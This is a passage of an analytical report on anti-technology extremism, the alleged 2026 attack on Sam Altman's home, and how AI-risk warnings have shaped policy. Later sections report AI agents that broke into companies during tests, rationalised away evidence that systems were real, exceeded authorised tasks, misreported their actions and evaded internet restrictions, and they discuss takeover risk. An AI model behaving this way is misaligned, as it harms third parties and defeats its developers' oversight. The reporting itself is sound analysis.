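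In 2011, Anders Breivik, a far-right terrorist who murdered 77 people in Norway, copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) describes how "eco-fascists", who want to protect nature as the home of a white race, turned Kaczynski into a kind of saint, adding a halo to his photograph and wishing him a happy birthday online. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted Kaczynski's criticisms of the left. Some eco-fascists wrote to Kaczynski in prison, but he wanted nothing to do with them. He called himself an "adversary" of eco-fascists and described Nazism as a "kook ideology". He also rejected their racism, partly for the tactical reason that he thought a revolution would need people of every race.

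Breivik and the Buffalo attacker are poor evidence that a warning about technology leads to violence. They took from Kaczynski the pages on leftists, which had little to do with machines, and attacked the kinds of people that far-right terrorists usually attack. They seem to have read him because they already admired political violence and hated the left. ICCT notes that far-right terrorists who called themselves eco-fascists had not attacked pipelines or dams. Kaczynski may have more influence on the choice of targets in future, because eco-fascists online share calls to attack power grids and technology companies, and a small group called the Green Brigade set fire to a Swedish mink farm in 2020.

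Mauro Lubrano, a researcher on terrorism, has written the fullest recent account of these groups. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025), a summary of his book of the same name, describes three currents that share a hatred of technology.

| Current | Why they hate technology | Whom or what they attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchists | It lets an elite build a "prison-society" | Mostly infrastructure, research centres and technology companies, usually without trying to kill |
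| Eco-extremists | It is at war with nature | Universities and research centres, but also banks, malls and public events |
| Eco-fascists | It cuts a race off from its land | Mostly non-white people and "race traitors", and sometimes infrastructure |

According to Lubrano, all three currents see technology as a single "megamachine" that includes the people who serve it, so they think reforming any one part is useless. They also expect a catastrophe, want to hasten it, and act alone or in small cells without a leader. Kaczynski had put forward nearly all of this, which is why each current can use his ideas.

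Lubrano calls the ideology flexible, but that flexibility is also a problem for his account. He counts the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, where the gunman was trying to kill Hispanic people in a shop, as an eco-fascist attack. If anti-technology extremism covers both that massacre and an anarchist's arson at a laboratory, it is unclear how much opposition to technology explains. It explains the arson quite well, but racism is enough to explain the massacre.

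GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes extremists whose goal is wholly about technology, such as destroying industry or AI, from those who belong to an older movement and add technology to its existing list of complaints. A warning about machines could plausibly push someone into the first group, while people in the second would be dangerous anyway. Lubrano describes all three currents as a fringe that is unlikely to threaten society's survival.

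### Fear of technology and support for violence

GNET also quotes a survey, published in 2026 in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*, that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence among U.S. adults". This doesn't show that frightening people about technology makes them violent, because the survey could have found the same association even if fear had no effect.

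In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 200 distrust every institution. They are more likely than the rest to fear technology, because they don't trust the companies that make it, and to support violence, because they don't trust elections or courts. In the table, fear makes no difference to support for violence, which is 20% among the distrustful and 5% among the rest.

| Group | Afraid of technology | Supporters of violence among them | Not afraid | Supporters of violence among them |
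|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust every institution | 120 | 24 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 160 | 8 (5%) | 640 | 32 (5%) |
| Total | 280 | 32 (11.4%) | 720 | 48 (6.7%) |

In the bottom row, frightened people are 1.7 times as likely to support violence, but distrust accounts for the whole difference.

Researchers can deal with this by comparing people who are equally distrustful, and when they call an association "robust" they usually mean that it still held in some comparisons of this kind. But they can only allow for things they measured. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that young Americans are more likely than older ones to support political violence. If young Americans were also more afraid of technology, age alone would produce a link between that fear and support for violence. The cause might also run the other way, because someone who already likes the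 idea of violence may look for a frightening enemy, much as Breivik looked for quotations.

Even if fear of technology did make people more willing to support violence, the warnings might not be what frightened them. A translator who has lost her work to a program can fear computers without having read Good's warnings. Also, far more people support violence in surveys than ever commit it, so we can learn little from a survey of the general public about the few who do.

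### The attack on Sam Altman's home

People argue most about the attack of 10 April 2026. The main account of the authorities' allegations is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). According to the affidavit, at about 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, some three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

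Villalobos says that officers found more incendiary devices on Moreno-Gama, along with a document in three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", carried his name and said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors, and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". The second, about "our impending extinction", discussed the danger AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college the same day.

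If he wrote the document, he differed from Kaczynski, for whom intelligent machines were a side issue. The alleged writings are about AI, the companies that build it and human extinction. They do not fit any of Lubrano's three currents very well, because they are much closer to the fear of Turing, Wiener and Good than to a hatred of technology in general. The attack is therefore a harder case for people who warn about AI than anything Kaczynski did.

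The federal government charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in American law includes firebombs. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the local US attorney as saying he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. It adds that Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent.

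California has separately charged Moreno-Gama with more serious crimes. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. One of the attempted murder charges concerns a security guard at Altman's home, according to ABC News (2026). The state charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life. On 5 May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. AP reported that day that officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack.

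His lawyers dispute the prosecution's account. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" after his first court appearance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She said he had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in an acute mental health crisis, without any desire to harm. His parents said he had never hurt anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in the spring that there was no evidence of such problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

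The defence's account has since gained some support. A judge agreed to a mental health evaluation in May. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment in place of prosecution. Ward said that the defence was not asking for diversion at that time, and that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis during the events and was now being treated. The judge set 19 August for a preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

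Police had meanwhile been investigating whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it gave the police a reason to want to talk to her.

Illness and ideas can both be part of the explanation here, as they were in Fleming's account of Kaczynski. If the allegations are right, psychosis might explain why a man who feared extinction tried to kill someone when nearly everyone else who fears it does not, and his beliefs about AI would explain why he chose Altman. Without those beliefs, he might have attacked someone else instead, but nobody can know that from a single case.

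### Other attacks

Four days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported plans for a data centre in his district. Tech Policy Press' *To mitigate anti-tech violence, strengthen democracy* treats the shooting as part of an accelerating trend, which it attributes to opposition to AI buildings, technology companies' closeness to the government, and fear of what AI will do to society.

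People who live near a data centre may object to how much water and power it uses without having any opinion about whether machines will escape human control. We therefore can't learn anything from the note in Indianapolis about the effect of warnings like Good's. Many attacks on technology companies have even less to do with the technology. In 2025 people set fire to Tesla cars and showrooms in several countries, mostly because they were angry about Elon Musk's politics.

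In August 2025 Lubrano told Combs (2025), in *Anti-tech extremism*, that problems caused by AI, such as lost jobs, might prompt anarchists and eco-terrorists to do more to publicise their message. The Carnegie Endowment now lists fear of AI among the motives for political violence that are not clearly left-wing or right-wing. That category seems to fit the attacks of April 2026 better than Lubrano's account does, since neither the note in Indianapolis nor the document in San Francisco obviously came from an older extremist movement.

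### Who was to blame

Some people in the AI industry blamed the rhetoric of AI's critics for the attack on Altman's home. They argued that if people keep hearing that a few companies are about to kill everyone, one of them may eventually decide that killing the head of a company is self-defence.

Within hours, Altman wrote a blog post about the threats against him. He included a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The hope is sensible, since Kaczynski's victims also had families and he found it easier to write about "technicians" than about them.

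The organisations that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Both organisations argued that frightened people need peaceful ways to act.

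The industry's argument leaves out several steps. A person can believe that AI may cause human extinction and still have good reasons not to attack anyone. Killing is wrong, and killing the head of one company would not stop that company, let alone its competitors, and would probably turn the public against the cause. Someone who accepts the warning must also believe that violence would work, that it is permissible, and that peaceful methods would not be enough before the warning could lead them to throw the firebomb. Kaczynski argued for all three of these beliefs, but Wiener and Good did not argue for any of them, and PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute don't either.

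It would also be odd to blame only the critics for talk of extinction. Altman signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so if such a warning is incitement, some of the industry's leaders are guilty of it too. The industry's objection to the critics' tone is stronger. Calling AI researchers murderers adds nothing to the argument that AI is dangerous and makes it easier to think of them as legitimate targets, so campaigners can leave it out without weakening their warnings.

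Whether a warning might inspire a crime also has no bearing on whether it is true. If a chemical plant is leaking, it will still be leaking after someone attacks its manager. The people who reported the leak should keep warning about it, while taking care how they speak.

Others blamed the industry's habit of describing AI as inevitable. They argued that people who are told that no law or vote can stop a technology they fear will see no point in writing to their representatives. This is partly right, but someone who believed that AI was inevitable would have no reason to throw a firebomb either, and would more likely do nothing. The dangerous belief is that politics cannot stop the technology but violence can, which is what Kaczynski meant when he said that revolution was easier than reform. Companies that call AI inevitable encourage only the first part of that belief.

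The argument for peaceful outlets also does not fully explain this case. Ward said her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" on AI, and he had found PauseAI's forum two years before the attack. If the allegations are true, he had an outlet and it was not enough. Outlets may still help others, because people whom a campaign has kept away from violence do not appear in court records. But nobody can promise that campaigning will stop the next attack, and the industry cannot promise that silence would stop it either.

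Officials could make matters worse by treating peaceful critics as suspects. According to Tech Policy Press, American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition when it should be taking people's concerns seriously. A resident who objects to a data centre at a council meeting, then learns that the police have opened a file on her, has reason to doubt that meetings are worth attending. Lubrano warned in 2025 that too heavy a response might confirm what extremists already believe, and thought proportionate police and intelligence work should be enough for now.

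## How AI risk arguments have been received since 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

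In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of two of OpenAI's main rivals, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, also signed. The statement contained no specific demands. The head of a company could sign it and go on training new models, which may be why more company heads signed it than the letter.

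The British government then held a summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI might do catastrophic harm. They promised to keep talking but accepted no limits. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test AI models.

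The alarm soon faded. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework* that in 2023 OpenAI openly wanted the government to license powerful models. Later summits dealt mostly with investment, national independence and AI adoption, while the American federal government opposed state attempts to regulate AI. This is roughly the cycle that Downs described, and the British institute outlived the alarm, as he would have expected. Anthropic (2026) mentions in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the institute reported an incident while testing one of the company's models.

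### Agents outside their tests

In 2026, people warning about machine intelligence could point to particular machines, which they could seldom do before 2023. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was responsible and that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test its agents were taking. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies during tests.

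By September Anthropic had found a fourth case. Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly left a connection open when setting up the test. Anthropic at first treated the cases as mainly operational failures. After a longer investigation, it decided that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

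These failures resemble Wiener's war game much more than Butler's rival species, because the models were pursuing a purpose that people had given them. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly. When the company recreated the situation in a simulation, the worst model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in about 30%.

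On 16 November California sued OpenAI, seeking damages and a court order. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products were, and that the company admitted "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

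"Lost control" can mean that agents did something their developer had not authorised and would have stopped if it had noticed. It can also mean that people could not stop a machine even after they noticed, which is what worried Turing and Good. The eighty cases are of the first kind and do not show that the second has happened, but they do suggest that developers are slow to notice, which is also why Wiener's driver hit the wall.

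Events like these seem to have moved officials and executives more than argument had. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House's tone changed remarkably in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, changed his mind too. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that in 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. In September 2026 he wrote that the situation was "totally different".

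### The people giving the warnings

Hinton is harder for officials to dismiss than Good was in 1965, because he has a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that Hinton was due to brief the leaders of all 27 EU countries in Dublin on 13 November. It was their first summit devoted to AI, though most of them had come to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

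Hinton said he had himself been frightened by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano has led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In the first of three lectures named after Hinton, in Toronto on 9 November, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens in the world and nobody could stop them.

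His figures are lower than that sentence may suggest. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. In Toronto he said that any such number expresses a subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if the industry developed AI as fast as possible, but he expected development to go more slowly. These figures are consistent with his warning of a high risk, because 15% is a very high chance of catastrophe.

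Hinton has put the risk that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia, called a figure of 10% "not grounded on science". He is right that nobody has a scientific method for calculating the risk, but that also means nobody can show it is close to zero.

The most surprising warnings have come from the heads of the laboratories. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Altman did so five months after the firebomb attack on his home. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned three days before Amodei's essay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

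Critics have sometimes dismissed such warnings from executives as a way to advertise how powerful their products are. Infobae reports a similar criticism of AI safety charities, some of which raise money and benefit from urgency. Such a motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false, and it hardly explains why a researcher would give up his job. President Trump, who called the idea that AI would take over a "hoax", asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to ignore them, but people who ask for rules that would cost them a fortune are usually more believable.

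AI companies that call for regulation may not expect it to cost them much. In June OpenAI called for compulsory government tests of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had both real safety concerns and a business interest, since large companies can afford such tests more easily than smaller competitors.

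### What the public says

In a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is easy to agree with, since people give up nothing by saying so. About as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told reporters his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own, which is what the car workers feared in 1949.

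Between 13 and 15 September, a Public First poll for Politico asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries to choose between pausing and continuing work on more powerful AI. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in each country 45% to 51% agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that this work should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted it to continue because of the benefits they expected. The pause option combined two ideas, so it did not quite suit people who wanted a pause but thought AI was not yet advanced enough.

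Between 55% and 65% of people in each country polled put the risk of AI destroying humanity at moderate or higher, and on average 12% thought it almost certain. These answers measure public worry and are not reliable evidence about the risk itself. The poll started the day after Amodei's essay appeared, so worry may have been at a peak.

The public was already uneasy about AI before the events of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in August 2023 that 72% of 1,001 American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The later figure of 64% does not show that support has fallen, because the two polls asked different questions of different groups. Three years after the 2023 poll, public opinion had not produced a federal law.

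One reason the warnings have changed little may be that many people want conflicting things. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% opposed one, while nearly half said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks. The Associated Press poll also found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither had much to lose by waiting.

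### What the warners asked for and what they got

American states acted first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills focused less on liability and more on transparency. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful AI.

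FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the incidents covered by the California and New York laws include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. This provision is far more direct than the clause about superhuman AI in the 2003 nanotechnology law. But under California's law, SB 53, the developer writes its own safety plan, and the state sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

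The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks. It also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, a rule that the European Commission proposed in 2021 and that was due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

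On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington for less than a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes its request for help with tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 1,200, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

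The White House answered with voluntary measures. In June Trump had issued an order that invited developers to submit their models for testing before release but ruled out compulsory approval. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The same day he told federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). People worried about AI had used that term for the machines they feared, but Trump, who thinks an AI takeover is a hoax, applied it to today's software.

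The voluntary system may be stricter in practice than on paper. Before July the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifted them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

That bill is one of three serious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

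| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

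The SAFE AI Act would come closest to dealing with Good's intelligence explosion, because officials could require companies to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so a rule about what companies may sell would have come too late. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. The bill currently has one Republican backer.

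Congress has been slow with much milder bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven bills had passed a House committee in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had helped write them, called the process "frustratingly slow".

### Who gains from going ahead

In the 1960s nobody made much money from machine intelligence. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that both had filed to go public, and raises the question of how investors would react to a slowdown. It also notes that competition law might forbid rivals from agreeing to one. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

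The rivalry with China is the most common argument in Washington against restraint. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's new Super Intelligence Force, says that if Americans slowed down, their adversaries would not. Vinge made the same argument in 1993, and it doesn't rule out an agreement that both sides could verify. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have agreed that AI needs safeguards. They would still have to agree on which safeguards to adopt and how to detect violations.

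The armed forces also have an interest in AI. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number at nearly a thousand and said both employers were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. Weizenbaum had hoped for this kind of refusal, but here it came from a whole company, and its competitors saw a chance to replace it.

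Companies have also lobbied against regulation while asking for it. Vox reported that OpenAI worked behind the scenes to weaken the European Union's rules while saying in 2023 that it wanted regulation. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 presidential campaign to far exceed what the industry and its opponents spent on the 2026 midterms.

Most of the conditions that once kept the warnings from having an effect have therefore eased, but restraint has become far more expensive.

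| Condition | Before 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something definite to object to | Rarely | Named models and documented break-ins |
| Standing of the warners | A few eminent people, whom others in the field contradicted | Hinton, Christiano and the heads of the main laboratories |
| Advice from researchers | Mostly to wait | Many want the means to slow down |
| Requests officials could grant | Few and vague | Audits, tests before release, power to block a model |
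| Office responsible for the subject | None | Testing institutes and the Super Intelligence Force |
| Cost of restraint | Low | Very high |

### Whether the warnings have slowed anything

An optimist can say that the warnings are finally working. Wiener and Good never persuaded anyone to stop a project for even a day, but on 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. OpenAI gave up an early launch on the day Anthropic released a competing model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after an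 agent got around its internet restrictions.

A pessimist can reply that everyone is now listening and AI is still speeding up. OpenAI planned to train the shelved model further for later versions, so it was postponing a product. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a test made of jobs that take a freelance worker about ten hours, on which the share AI did acceptably rose from less than 2% to about 40% within a year. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years.

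Rapid progress does not prove that the warnings have had no effect, because nobody knows how fast it would have been without them. Observers can also mistake a delayed release for a slowdown in development. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory takes six months to build a model and two months to check it. If it starts the next model during the checks, it releases every model two months late but still releases one every six months. If it waits for the checks to end, it finishes a model only every eight months, and in the two years after its first model it builds three more instead of four. Only the second policy slows the technology down, but outsiders who see a single late release can't tell which policy the laboratory has adopted.

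The best evidence would come from inside the companies. It would favour the optimist if auditors found a fault and a company stopped training because of it, especially while a competitor was ahead. A federal law with the power to block a model would also support the optimist if an official had used it against a company that objected. The pessimist's case would be stronger if auditors reported serious faults and training continued anyway, if the companies kept the auditors' findings secret, or if Congress passed none of the three proposals after another year of break-ins.

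Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, wants companies to slow down now so that governments have time to build the means of stopping later. He thinks agreeing in principle to stop in an emergency is not enough, because the means to do so may not exist by then. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the independent committees meant to check on them should meet by 31 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force's report on the risks is due around the same time.
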